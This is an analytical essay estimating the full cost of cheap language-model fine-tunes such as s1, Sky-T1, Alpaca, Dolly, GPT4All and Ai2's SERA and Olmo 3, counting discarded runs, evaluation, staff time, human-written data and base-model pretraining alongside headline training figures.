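The final run was short because training time rises with the amount of text, and the selection steps had cut the text by a factor of more than 40. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on the full pool, the run took 394 GPU-hours, which would cost over $1,100 at the hourly rate used to price the final run at $20. The selection steps cost perhaps $700 and saved more than that on each training run. This spending makes sense for a team that expects to train many times, but the price of one run is then an even smaller share of the project's cost.

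A week after the release, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained again. The new model, s1.1, solved 15 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME without extra prompting at test time, up from 8. The team had already chosen the questions, so the new traces would have cost about $50 at the Bespoke-Stratos price. They also tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher, at additional cost, but got worse results than with R1 and left them out of the paper.

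### Work done by people

All these pipelines depend on text that people wrote, most of which someone else had already paid for. The 175 examples behind Alpaca came from the self-instruct researchers, who had published them with their method, so Taori and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of writing them. At half an hour per example and $50 an hour, writing a similar set would cost about $4,400, more than seven times Alpaca's headline figure.

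Most of the questions collected for s1 came from mathematics competitions, examinations and existing test sets. The team added 182 questions, about 0.3 percent of the total, from Stanford's PhD qualifying examinations in statistics, with handwritten solutions. Stanford had written these to examine its students, so the s1 team could use them at no extra cost. Someone outside a university would have to hire an expert. At $50 an hour and two hours for each question and its proof, the 182 would cost about $18,000, far more than the rest of the s1 pipeline put together.

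Databricks, a data-software company, built its second chatbot without a teacher model. Its first, Dolly, used Alpaca's dataset. When customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, Databricks answered that they probably could not, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competitors. For Dolly 2.0, more than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote 15,000 prompt-response pairs during March and April 2023, according to the company's *Free Dolly* (2023).

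Databricks had employees write in eight categories, including brainstorming, summarising and answering questions. They could not use generative AI, or any website except Wikipedia. Halfway through, the company also let them answer questions that colleagues had written. Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT* quotes these rules from the dataset's documentation. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described a system of incentives in which employees submitted examples and improved each other's in a "gamified" manner.

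Databricks did not say what this cost. If employees took ten minutes per pair, the 15,000 pairs took 2,500 hours, which comes to $125,000 at $50 an hour. Ten minutes seems about right for the length of the texts. The published file is 13.1 megabytes, or about 870 characters per pair, and some of that is passages copied from Wikipedia. At five minutes per pair, the cost would still be over $60,000.

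At the Alpaca team's price of under a cent per example, a teacher model could have produced 15,000 examples for less than $150. Even the lower estimate for human writing is more than 400 times that. Headline figures can be this low largely because teacher models have replaced human writers. Databricks had a commercial reason to pay people, but a clause about competing products is unlikely to deter someone who intends to misuse a model.

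### Data that is already public

A fair objection to counting any of these costs is that every team except LMSYS published its dataset, so the next person can download it for free. Databricks trained the first Dolly on Alpaca's dataset and paid nothing for the data, because the Alpaca team had already paid OpenAI. Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) describes training the model in 30 minutes on a single machine, and the company later put the cost at under $30.

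The objection holds for the cost of repeating a fine-tune, but publication also helps people who want to improve on the original. A newcomer could take the s1 questions and buy traces from a better teacher, as the s1 team did. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's price, 4.7 million tokens would cost about $18.

The saving disappears when the published data does not cover what somebody wants a model to learn. The Sky-T1, s1 and Bespoke-Stratos datasets are mainly maths, with some code and science. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets consist of everyday instructions. Anyone who wants a different skill can copy the method, but has to find new questions, generate new traces and check them.

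Checking may well be the hardest of these to do cheaply. NovaSky could discard wrong answers automatically because each maths problem came with a solution and each coding problem with tests. Claude could grade the attempts for s1 because it had reference solutions to compare them with. Where there are no reliable answers, as with a laboratory procedure that nobody has written up, a teacher model may produce thousands of plausible but wrong traces, and another model may fail to detect the errors.

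An expert would then have to read them. At ten minutes per example and $50 an hour, checking 1,000 examples would take 167 hours and cost about $8,300. The expert would also have to read the examples that fail. If only one in four passed, as with the maths solutions under NovaSky's original checker, getting 1,000 good examples would cost about $33,000.

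## Training runs that the bills leave out

A team with a finished dataset rarely knows how best to train on it, or whether a different dataset would have worked better. Researchers make development runs to find out, and they usually report some of them because the results show that their choices mattered.

### The other s1 models

Muennighoff and colleagues reported at least five training runs besides the one that produced s1. Three used other sets of 1,000 examples from the same pool: a random set, the examples with the longest traces, and a set chosen only for variety. The resulting models solved 26.7 to 36.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 50.0 percent for s1 without extra prompting. A fourth run used all 59,000 examples and took 394 GPU-hours, but brought no substantial gain.

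If each of the small runs took 7 GPU-hours, like the final run, the total is:

394 + (3 × 7) + 7 = 422 GPU-hours

This is about 60 times the final run. It would cost about $1,215 at the rate behind Muennighoff's $20 estimate, or $844 at $2 per GPU-hour. In the fifth run, the team lowered the maximum length of training passages, and the score fell to 30.0 percent. That run would add at most about $20.

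The multiple of 60 depends almost entirely on the 394-GPU-hour run. Without it, the reported runs come to about 35 GPU-hours, or $100. It is unclear whether the long run helped the team develop its method. They may have trained on everything first and then looked for a smaller set. Or they may have settled on 1,000 examples early and done the long run later to show readers that the small set lost little, in which case the $1,100 was a cost of writing the paper.

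The figure of 422 GPU-hours is a lower bound on the computing the team used for training, because it covers only runs that appear in the paper. Crashed runs and early trials of the settings would add to it. The team used 90 AIME questions during development, presumably to compare versions.

The best of the three rejected sets scored 13.3 points below s1, but that is only four problems out of 30, and chance could easily account for much of the gap. To be sure of the difference, a team would have to train each version several times and test it on more problems.

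### Sky-T1's discarded versions

NovaSky gave no training times for its earlier trials, which used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the APPS collection of coding problems raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, only from 42.6 to 46.3 percent. Models of both sizes also tended to produce repetitive text.

NovaSky trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 to 4,000 maths problems, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7 to 43.3 percent. When the group added coding examples from APPS, the score fell to 36.7 percent. Adding harder maths and coding problems brought it back to 43.3 percent and improved the model's coding.

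Training time is roughly proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the number of weights. The final run took 152 GPU-hours for 17,000 examples, or 8.9 GPU-hours per thousand. The table applies that rate to the discarded runs, on the assumption that they also made three passes through the data and that 2,500 of the 5,000 coding examples in the final dataset came from APPS.

| Discarded run | Assumed examples | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.96 per GPU-hour |
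|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, coding | 2,500 | 5 | $14 |
| 14 billion weights, coding | 2,500 | 10 | $29 |
| 32 billion weights, maths | 3,500 | 31 | $93 |
| 32 billion weights, maths and coding | 6,000 | 54 | $159 |
| Total | | 100 | $295 |

These four runs would add about $300 to the headline figure of $450, or about $400 if all 5,000 coding examples came from APPS. The true total is probably higher, since NovaSky may have made several trials with the smaller models and described only one in detail.

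The maths-only run had already matched the final model's AIME score, at an estimated cost of $93, so someone who cared only about competition maths could have stopped there. The later runs were for coding. NovaSky made its last change to the recipe because the AIME score had dropped by two problems, which may have been partly due to chance.

These estimates don't show that the s1 team experimented far more than NovaSky. Reviewers expect ablations in a research paper, whereas a blog post need only include the failures its writers find interesting.

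### A thousand experiments

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, searched much more systematically for a good way to build reasoning data. Their project grew out of Bespoke-Stratos. They divided the search into six steps: finding questions, mixing sources, filtering the questions, choosing how many answers to collect per question, filtering the answers and choosing a teacher. At each step, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples for every option, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on each dataset, and generally carried the option with the best test scores into the next step. They compared 62 sources of questions in the first step alone, and the whole search took more than 1,000 experiments.

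They then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on it. Their statement of compute requirements gives costs for individual items but no total for the project. The next table scales up these costs, assuming $2 per GPU-hour for H100s and for evaluation, and $1.50 for the older A100s.

| Item | Published quantity | Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher output for experiments | About $300 per dataset | 1,000 datasets | $300,000 |
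| Training for experiments | 25,000 A100-hours for 1.2 million examples | 1,000 runs of 658 GPU-hours | $990,000 |
| Evaluation for experiments | 32 GPU-hours per evaluation of the final model | 1,000 evaluations | $64,000 |
| Teacher output for the final dataset | 22,000 H100-hours | None beyond the hourly rate | $44,000 |
| Final run | 25,000 A100-hours | None beyond the hourly rate | $37,500 |

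On these assumptions, the experiments cost about $1.35 million, roughly 17 times as much as the final dataset and final run together. This estimate is rough and could well be too high, because some experiments probably shared a dataset and some used far fewer than 31,600 examples. Even a third of it would be several times the cost of the final model. The team worked largely on public and university supercomputers, so it probably paid little of this at market rates. Guha and colleagues called such exploration "prohibitively expensive for many researchers".

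The project gained a lot from the computing. Over four generations of datasets, its 7-billion-parameter models went from solving 12.7 percent of the 2025 AIME problems to 53.3 percent. OpenThinker3-7B also scored 69.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, well above Sky-T1, although NovaSky had found only modest gains from models of this size. Much of the difference must come from the amount of training data, since OpenThinker3-7B had about 70 times as many examples as Sky-T1.

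*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. The team ran more than 100 ablations, each on 10,000 examples. One fine-tune took 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which contain a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The ablations therefore took at least 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting teacher output and testing. The team's best model has four times as many weights as the ablation models and was trained on ten times as many examples, so its final run would have taken about 6,400 GPU-hours if it made the same number of passes over the data. The search would then have cost at least two and a half times as much as the final run.

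### Runs that papers don't report

A few recent papers disclose how much computing went into runs whose results they left out, and the amounts vary widely. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that the unreported preliminary and ablation runs for its original experiments used about as much computing as the main runs. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a fine-tuning study, preliminary, debugging and failed runs took 6 of the 67 GPU-days. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), failed runs, pilots and tuning settings took about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours.

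The last two studies were mostly planned comparisons, so nearly every run produced a result worth publishing. More computing goes unreported when researchers are still inventing the method. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which adapts image-recognition models to new kinds of pictures, used 34,673 GPU-hours over the whole project, seven times the 4,947 used for the final runs. *It's All Training* (2026) counted every job run on its cluster during the development of a synthetic training dataset. The final version took 6,145 of the 16,044 GPU-hours, and exploration took the rest.

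The same pattern appears at a scale closer to the low-cost fine-tunes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of small models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, used 109 GPU-hours on rented gaming cards, for a total computing bill of $88.60. The main experiment's training runs took 45 of those hours. By contrast, ablations added only about 20 percent to the main experiments in *R2V Agent* (2026), which trains small models to call larger ones for help.

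No single multiplier can therefore convert the figure for a final run into a project total. Most of these ratios fall between 1.2 and 7, but they usually compare a project with a whole set of main experiments. The ratio to a single final run would be much higher.

### The cost of testing

Developers also have to test each version before they can compare it with the others. For s1, a test took little compute. Its three benchmarks contain 728 questions, so one pass at 4,000 tokens per answer produces about 3 million tokens. An H100 generating 1,000 tokens per second would need less than an hour for this, while the training took 7 GPU-hours.

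Guha and colleagues reported that one evaluation of OpenThinker3-7B took 32 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as the s1 training run, even though OpenThinker3-7B is a much smaller model than s1. They tested it on 12 benchmarks and repeated most of them, running the AIME ten times to reduce the effect of luck. Repeating benchmarks ranks training recipes more reliably, but it can make testing a small fine-tune more expensive than training it.

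Over a whole project, evaluation's share of compute varies with the number of tests per trained model. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which reports on fine-tuning models to complete code without inventing functions, includes discarded runs in its total of about 1,100 GPU-hours. The team completed 427 evaluations and 35 training runs, and evaluation took nearly 500 of those hours. Evaluation's share was much smaller in *It's All Training*, at 71 of 16,044 GPU-hours, because generating the data used so much compute.

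### Whether to count ablations

The price of a fine-tune can reasonably exclude ablations, since a newcomer can repeat s1 without knowing how the random set performed. Some ablations also aren't part of the search. Researchers train on a random selection mainly as a baseline, and few would expect it to perform best.

Ablations can make a recipe cheaper for the next team. Guha and colleagues found that filtering the teacher's answers gave no significant improvement, so they skipped that step, which Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos had both included. The s1 results fit this finding, since the team's own grader judged only 53.6 percent of its 1,000 training solutions correct. Someone building similar data could perhaps save much of the cost of checking answers, though this may not hold if the teacher is usually wrong about the subject.

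The argument for counting these runs is that the winning recipe was only one of many plausible ones. Two sensible alternatives, choosing the longest traces and choosing the most varied questions, both did worse than the combination in s1. The range was much wider for agents. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 ways of obtaining tasks, and scores on a test of fixing software bugs ran from zero to 32 percent. A team that picked one method and trained once could have scored almost anywhere in that range.

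A new task may need new ablations because findings carry over only in part. Raoof and colleagues had the results of the earlier project, which shares several authors with theirs. Two of its lessons held for agents: the strongest model was not the best teacher, and it helped to select questions that drew long answers from another model. But agents did better with about four sources of questions, whereas one or two had worked best for reasoning. Results also depended on the size of the dataset. Rewriting the task descriptions brought no reliable benefit with 10,000 examples, but a form of it helped with 100,000, so cheap small-scale trials would have been misleading.

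But some new tasks need very little searching. Guha and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and tried only three ways of preparing the data. All three raised accuracy from 27 percent to between 82 and 83 percent, above the teacher's 74 percent. One of them used no expert labels for training and kept only the answers on which most of the teacher's attempts agreed.

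The cost of adapting a recipe to a new task therefore falls between the cost to repeat and the cost to develop. The court example was probably near the low end because it had only three possible answers and about 1,500 labelled opinions for testing, so a poor recipe would have been obvious immediately. If no test existed for a skill, a team would have to build one before it could compare recipes.

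## Accounts of whole projects, with failed runs and staff time

Experiment tables leave out the runs researchers chose not to report and the hours staff worked, but a few teams have disclosed some of both.

### GPT4All

The company Nomic AI released the chatbot GPT4All in 2023, shortly after Alpaca. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues report in *GPT4All* that they sent prompts from three public datasets to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo between 20 and 26 March and collected about a million prompt-response pairs. Removing failed and malformed answers left 806,199 pairs. They then dropped one of the three sources because its answers were short and repetitive, and trained on the remaining 437,605 pairs. Like Alpaca, the model started from LLaMA 7B, but the team used LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

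The final run took about eight hours on eight A100s and cost $100, or $1.56 per GPU-hour. The team spent $800 in total on GPU rental, including several failed runs, and $500 on OpenAI's API. They reported "about four days work", which could mean four days for one person or for all five authors. The table shows the cost of both readings at $50 an hour and eight hours a day.

| What the total includes | Total | Multiple of the final run |
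|---|---|---|
| Final run | $100 | 1 |
| All GPU rental | $800 | 8 |
| GPU rental and teacher output | $1,300 | 13 |
| The same, plus four days' work by one person | $2,900 | 29 |
| The same, plus four days' work by five people | $9,300 | 93 |

Nomic could have reported a cost of $100 for its chatbot if it had counted costs as LMSYS did for Vicuna. Counting as the Alpaca team did would have given $600, the same as Alpaca's headline figure.

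Labour is the largest item even if only one person worked on the project. In a second paper with the same main title, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) no longer mentioned the four days. They wrote that GPU and API spending "dominated" their research and development costs, which is only true if the team's time was free.

The project was short partly because others had already done some of the work. The team took its prompts from public collections, followed the Alpaca team's advice on data, and cleaned the results with Atlas, Nomic's own tool for exploring large datasets. The $1,300 is therefore closer to the cost of adapting an existing method than of developing a new one.

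The first GPT4All averaged 60.3 percent on seven reasoning tests, slightly below the 61.0 percent of its base model, LLaMA 7B, although such tests are a poor measure of how well a chatbot converses. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, so Nomic repeated the training on another base model. The resulting model did not outperform other prominent open models. A third version, with a larger base model and 739,259 training pairs, had the best average of any model the team compared at the time. Anand and colleagues gave no costs for the two later models, so the cost of reaching that result is unknown.

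### SERA and its five prices

In January 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released a coding agent called SERA. A coding agent takes a description of a software problem, searches the code, edits it and submits a patch. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (*SERA*, 2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a teacher model doing this work.

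The researchers found a cheap way to generate training examples. They pick a random function in a working program and tell the teacher model that there is a bug related to it, usually without knowing of one. The teacher finds something to improve, writes a patch, and then writes a description of the change like those programmers file. In a second attempt, it tries to reproduce the patch from the description alone. The researchers compare the two patches line by line, so they don't need to run tests. With up to 7,400 examples, they found no significant difference between models trained on matching patches and models trained on patches with no lines in common.

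Shen and colleagues put data generation and training together at 40 GPU-days (960 H100-hours), or $1,920 at $2 per GPU-hour. When it could handle about 64,000 tokens at once, the resulting model solved 54.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. At 32,000 tokens it solved 49.5 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the base model.

The $1,920 looks too low for that model. The training run with the same score used 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6, the larger of the project's two main teachers. At the paper's price of 17 cents each through an API, including training, these would cost about $4,300. All of them were second attempts, each of which required a first. If the 17 cents covers only one attempt, as the calculation behind it suggests, the first attempts would bring the total to about $7,200.

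Four other prices for SERA are in circulation, and they buy different things.

| Price | What it buys | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | The score of SkyRL-Agent, an earlier agent (39.4 percent) | A fitted curve, which gives $352 |
| $1,300 | An agent specialised in one codebase | Price per trajectory |
| $2,000 | SERA's best model | Reported GPU time |
| $9,000 | The score of Devstral Small 2, an open-weight model from Mistral (50.0 percent) | Prediction from a fitted curve |
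| $12,000 | The same score | Prediction, as given in the announcement |

The $400 and $12,000 figures come from Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents* (2026), and the $9,000 figure comes from the paper's introduction. Both sources give $1,300 as the cost of 8,000 trajectories. At the paper's price for self-hosted generation, however, 8,000 would cost about $1,500, and $1,300 would pay for 7,000.

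Most of these prices depend on how the score rises with spending. The researchers trained models on seven different amounts of data from GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller teacher, and tested each model three times with a context of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trajectories | Average score | Cost with rented GPUs | Cost with the teacher's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 | $37 |
| 750 | 36.4% | $140 | $69 |
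| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | $560 | $275 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | $784 | $386 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 | $1,469 |

The first $75 adds nine points to the base model's score. Spending 40 times as much adds another 13. To interpolate between these points and extend beyond them, the researchers fitted a curve:

score = c − a × cost^(−b)

Here c is the score the model would approach with unlimited spending, a sets how far below that score it starts, and b sets how quickly the gap closes. The fitted value of c is about 70 percent.

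The curve is reasonably reliable inside the measured range. Its estimate of $352 to match SkyRL-Agent's score lies between the costs of a model that fell just short, at $280, and one that just passed it, at $560. The predictions for Devstral Small 2 lie well outside the range, and for the same teacher and API they are $7,000 in one appendix and $23,000 in another. Nobody spent either sum, or the $9,000 or the $12,000. SERA's best model had already come within half a point of Devstral at the shorter context length, for between $2,000 and $7,200.

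Journalists conflated different prices for SERA. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported $400 as the cost of reproducing its main results, but Ai2 had given that figure as the cost of matching an older, weaker agent. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reported that training takes 40 GPU-days and costs between $400 and $12,000. For a fixed 40 GPU-days, that range would mean rates from $0.42 to $12.50 per GPU-hour.

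### SERA against earlier agents

Ai2 advertised SERA as 26 times cheaper than one earlier method and 57 times cheaper than another. The next table shows where these ratios come from. SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. SWE-smith inserted bugs into working programs, had a teacher model repair them and tested the repairs.

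| Agent | Score | Cost, according to Shen and colleagues | SERA's cost for the same score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent | 39.4% | $9,202 (4,601 H100-hours) | $352 | 26 |
| DeepSWE | 42.2% | $18,360 (9,180 H100-hours) | About $900 (interpolated) | 20 |
| SWE-smith | 32.6% | $3,395 (6,402 trajectories at about $0.52) | $60 | 57 |

DeepSWE, the best earlier open agent in the paper's comparison, scored higher than SkyRL-Agent, so $400 is not quite enough to match DeepSWE's score. Matching it would take about $900.

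The ratio of 57 comes more from the teacher than from the new method. SWE-smith's trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an expensive commercial model. When Shen and colleagues used that teacher for both methods, with the same base model and 4,776 examples each, SERA still had an advantage, but a much smaller one, scoring 30.0 percent to SWE-smith's 25.3 percent. With GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, 400 examples were enough to reach 33.5 percent. Anyone using SWE-smith's method could also have switched to a cheaper teacher once one existed.

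These comparisons also cover only final runs, so they leave out what each team spent on finding its method. For SERA, there is an unusually frank account of that spending.

### How Ai2 found the method

Tim Dettmers, the Ai2 scientist who supervised SERA, described its history in a blog post. He switched to coding agents in August 2024 from a field where he was already well known. He first compared the trajectories of leading models with those of a small open-weight model that solved almost none of the SWE-bench problems. The small model kept misspelling function names and forgetting to close its commands. Software that corrected these errors, along with similar changes, raised its score to 24 percent without any training.

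By November he had moved on to a general framework for agents, and in February 2025 he stopped work because of his health. At about that time an intern, Ethan Shen, joined with no experience of coding agents. The project then went through three ways of generating data:

1. They split the task in two and taught the model to search code before teaching it to edit. Training on 500 search examples brought small models close to the best ones at searching, but the editing half needed so much data that the split saved nothing.
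2. They generated whole trajectories from artificial bugs. They tried to verify the results with tests, found this too much work for what was then nearly a one-person project, and settled for comparing patches.
3. They stopped inserting bugs and used vague prompts about working code, which became SERA.

The first approach gave what Dettmers called a state-of-the-art result, but the team chose not to publish it. Someone repeating SERA doesn't pay for this earlier work, but the team needed the second approach because it led them to start accepting unverified patches.

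The team had 32 GPUs for most of this work and 96 after its first breakthrough. At $2 an hour, 32 GPUs cost:

32 × 730 hours × $2 = about $47,000 a month

Ninety-six GPUs would cost $140,000 a month. About eleven months passed between Shen's arrival and the release, and even 32 GPUs for that whole period would cost $514,000. These figures cover available capacity rather than measured use. The team has not published how many hours the GPUs ran, and research clusters often stand idle while people write code or think.

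A lower estimate counts GPU time for the work the paper describes, at the paper's rates of 0.065 GPU-hours to generate a trajectory and 5.6 cents to train on one.

| Item | Published quantity | Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General datasets | Over 200,000 trajectories | Same rate for both teachers | $26,000 |
| Datasets for three single codebases | 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories each | None | About $20,000 |
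| Training for experiments | 78 experimental conditions | One run each on 4,000 trajectories | $17,000 |
| Total | | | $63,000 |

This is about 33 times the $1,920 and is equivalent to running 32 GPUs for six weeks. It excludes the first two approaches and the 234 test runs behind the paper's statistics. But the team generated far more data than it trained on and released the surplus for other researchers, so not all of the $46,000 for datasets was spent finding the recipe.

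Dettmers described SERA's staff as five researchers, while the paper lists one researcher, two engineers and two advisors. Ai2 wrote that a single researcher had largely built SERA, and GeekWire's *Ai2 cooks up open source coding agents* reported that Shen had done much of the development work. These accounts are compatible, since Dettmers recalled that two of the five joined late.

If Shen worked full time for the eleven months, he put in about 1,760 hours, worth $88,000 at $50 an hour, which is more than all the computing in the table. His time and the computing together come to about $151,000, or 79 times the $1,920. That total leaves out the other four people's time, and the true cost could easily be twice as much.

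### Olmo, from pretraining to fine-tuning

Ai2, which also builds the Olmo models from scratch, has published the most detailed measurements of the computing used in development. They cover GPU time and energy but not staff time.

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, studied an earlier series of models with up to 13 billion weights. Before and between the final runs, Ai2 made 813 development runs, which took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. The whole project therefore used about 1.7 times as much GPU time as the final runs alone, and 1.5 times as much electricity. Development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913.

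In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. Development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82 percent. In the earlier study, development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. Morrison et al. misread this as a share of about 50 percent, so they understate the increase.

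The 82 percent figure combines pretraining with post-training, the part that resembles what the low-cost projects do. Olmo 3's post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning. The ratio of each stage's total to its final runs varies widely across the three.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
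| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 3.2 |
| Later training of the base model, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 299,635 | 21,293 | 14 |
| Pairs of answers (DPO) | 67,269 | 1,947 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 12 |
| All post-training | 1,779,534 | 138,382 | 13 |
| Whole project | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 5.6 |

A developer can hardly afford to pretrain a large model three times to compare recipes, so the final run makes up a larger share of the cost in pretraining than in any other stage, while post-training runs are small enough to repeat. Morrison and colleagues add that every new stage has its own settings and data choices, and developers have to test options for each.

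The figure for fine-tuning on examples is the most comparable to those for Alpaca, Sky-T1 and s1. One of the final runs at this stage, which taught the 7-billion-weight model to follow instructions, took 167 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that run cost $334, and Ai2 could truthfully have announced that figure. Developing the whole fine-tuning stage took 278,342 GPU-hours, or about $557,000 at the same rate, shared among several models.

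None of these multiples includes generating the training data, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on the older AMD chips of Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Energy use can be compared across different chips, unlike GPU-hours. By the paper's estimates, generating data for post-training used about 14 times as much energy as the final post-training runs. Including data generation would therefore roughly double a multiple of 13.

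### The multipliers these accounts support

For computing alone, the multiples for the three efforts that resemble fine-tuning are 8 for GPT4All, 13 for Olmo 3's post-training and about 33 for SERA. These multiples vary far less than the cost of the final runs, which ranged from $100 to about $277,000. The estimates for s1 and OpenThoughts, about 60 and 17, are of the same order. Pretraining multiples are lower, at about 3 for Olmo 3 and less than 2 for the earlier series as a whole. Applying a pretraining multiple to a cheap fine-tune would therefore understate its development cost several times over.

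Including labour raises the multiples to between 29 and 93 for GPT4All and at least 79 for SERA. These multiples are much less stable, because wages don't fall when the training run costs less. If the SERA team had needed only $200 of GPU time for its final model, Shen's eleven months would still have been worth $88,000, and the multiple would have been ten times higher. For a very cheap fine-tune, it makes more sense to estimate the months of work directly than to multiply the headline figure.

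The range of 8 to 33 also can't be treated as general. Three of the four accounts come from Ai2, and each of the four has a different denominator: one chatbot, one coding agent, and two families of models. Nomic and the SERA team wanted to show how little their methods cost, which favours short accounts and low totals. Morrison and colleagues wanted to show how much computing goes unreported. Ai2 also publishes its experiments as research, so it probably runs more of them than a team that only wants a working model.

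All four projects also succeeded. A team that spends a year on the wrong approach usually releases neither a model nor its costs. Dettmers published nothing for about a year, and if the project had ended then, its costs would probably never have become public. Ratios calculated from finished models therefore leave out the risk of failure, which anyone deciding whether to attempt a new fine-tune has to allow for.

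## The base model: the largest cost, paid by someone else

All the costs counted so far come after a team has downloaded a base model for free. Training that model usually cost far more than the whole fine-tuning project, including failed runs and the team's time.

The comparison table from LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours for LLaMA 7B, the base of Alpaca, and 135,000 for LLaMA 13B, the base of the larger Vicuna model. Alpaca's final run took 24 GPU-hours, so Meta had used about 3,400 hours for each hour the Stanford team added. The larger Vicuna model took roughly 192 GPU-hours, a ratio of about 700 to one. Meta trained both LLaMA models on A100s. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, LLaMA 7B would have cost $123,000 and LLaMA 13B about $200,000.

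### Estimating the cost of Qwen2.5-32B

Alibaba did not publish the GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-32B, the model behind both Sky-T1 and s1. An outsider can estimate them from the model's size and the amount of text it saw:

arithmetic operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which brings the total to six per weight. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of AI hardware, applies this rule to Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and gets 5.88 × 10²³ operations.

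Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion weights, and Alibaba's training dataset for the Qwen2.5 series contained 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion = 3.51 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision most developers use for training. In practice, it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other processors. Meta reached between 380 and 430 trillion per second on each H100 when training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 400 trillion per second, Qwen2.5-32B would take:

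3.51 × 10²⁴ ÷ 400 trillion = 8.8 billion seconds = 2.44 million GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4.9 million.

Ai2's Olmo 3 offers a good check because its larger version is almost the same size as Qwen2.5-32B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each H100. At that speed, training Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens would take 2.55 million GPU-hours. But training runs crash and restart. Ai2 needed 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024 to train on 5.5 trillion tokens. That is about 977,000 GPU-hours, or 25 percent more than at full speed. At the slower pace, Qwen2.5-32B would take 3.2 million GPU-hours.

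DeepSeek's V3 provides another check. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than training Qwen2.5-32B did.

| Source of the training speed | GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-32B | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, at 400 trillion operations per second | 2.44 million | $2 | $4.9 million |
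| Olmo 3 at full speed | 2.55 million | $2 | $5.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.85 million | $2 | $5.7 million |
| Olmo 3 with interruptions | 3.20 million | $2 | $6.4 million |
| 35 percent of the chip's maximum | 2.82 million | $1.50 | $4.2 million |
| 15 percent of the chip's maximum | 6.57 million | $3 | $19.7 million |

The last two rows combine the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu assumed for chip efficiency and rental prices. The $19.7 million is probably too high, since Meta, Ai2 and DeepSeek all reached at least 30 percent efficiency. The most likely cost is $5 million to $6 million, provided the model was trained on the whole dataset. Alibaba reported the 18 trillion tokens for the series as a whole, and if the 32-billion-weight model was trained on only half of them, the cost would also halve.

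The table below uses 2.5 million GPU-hours and the same $2 rate for Qwen2.5-32B, and $1.50 for the LLaMA models.

| Fine-tune | Final run, GPU-hours | Base model, GPU-hours | Cost of the base | Base hours per hour of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 24 | 82,000 | $123,000 | 3,400 |
| Vicuna-13B | 192 | 135,000 | $203,000 | 700 |
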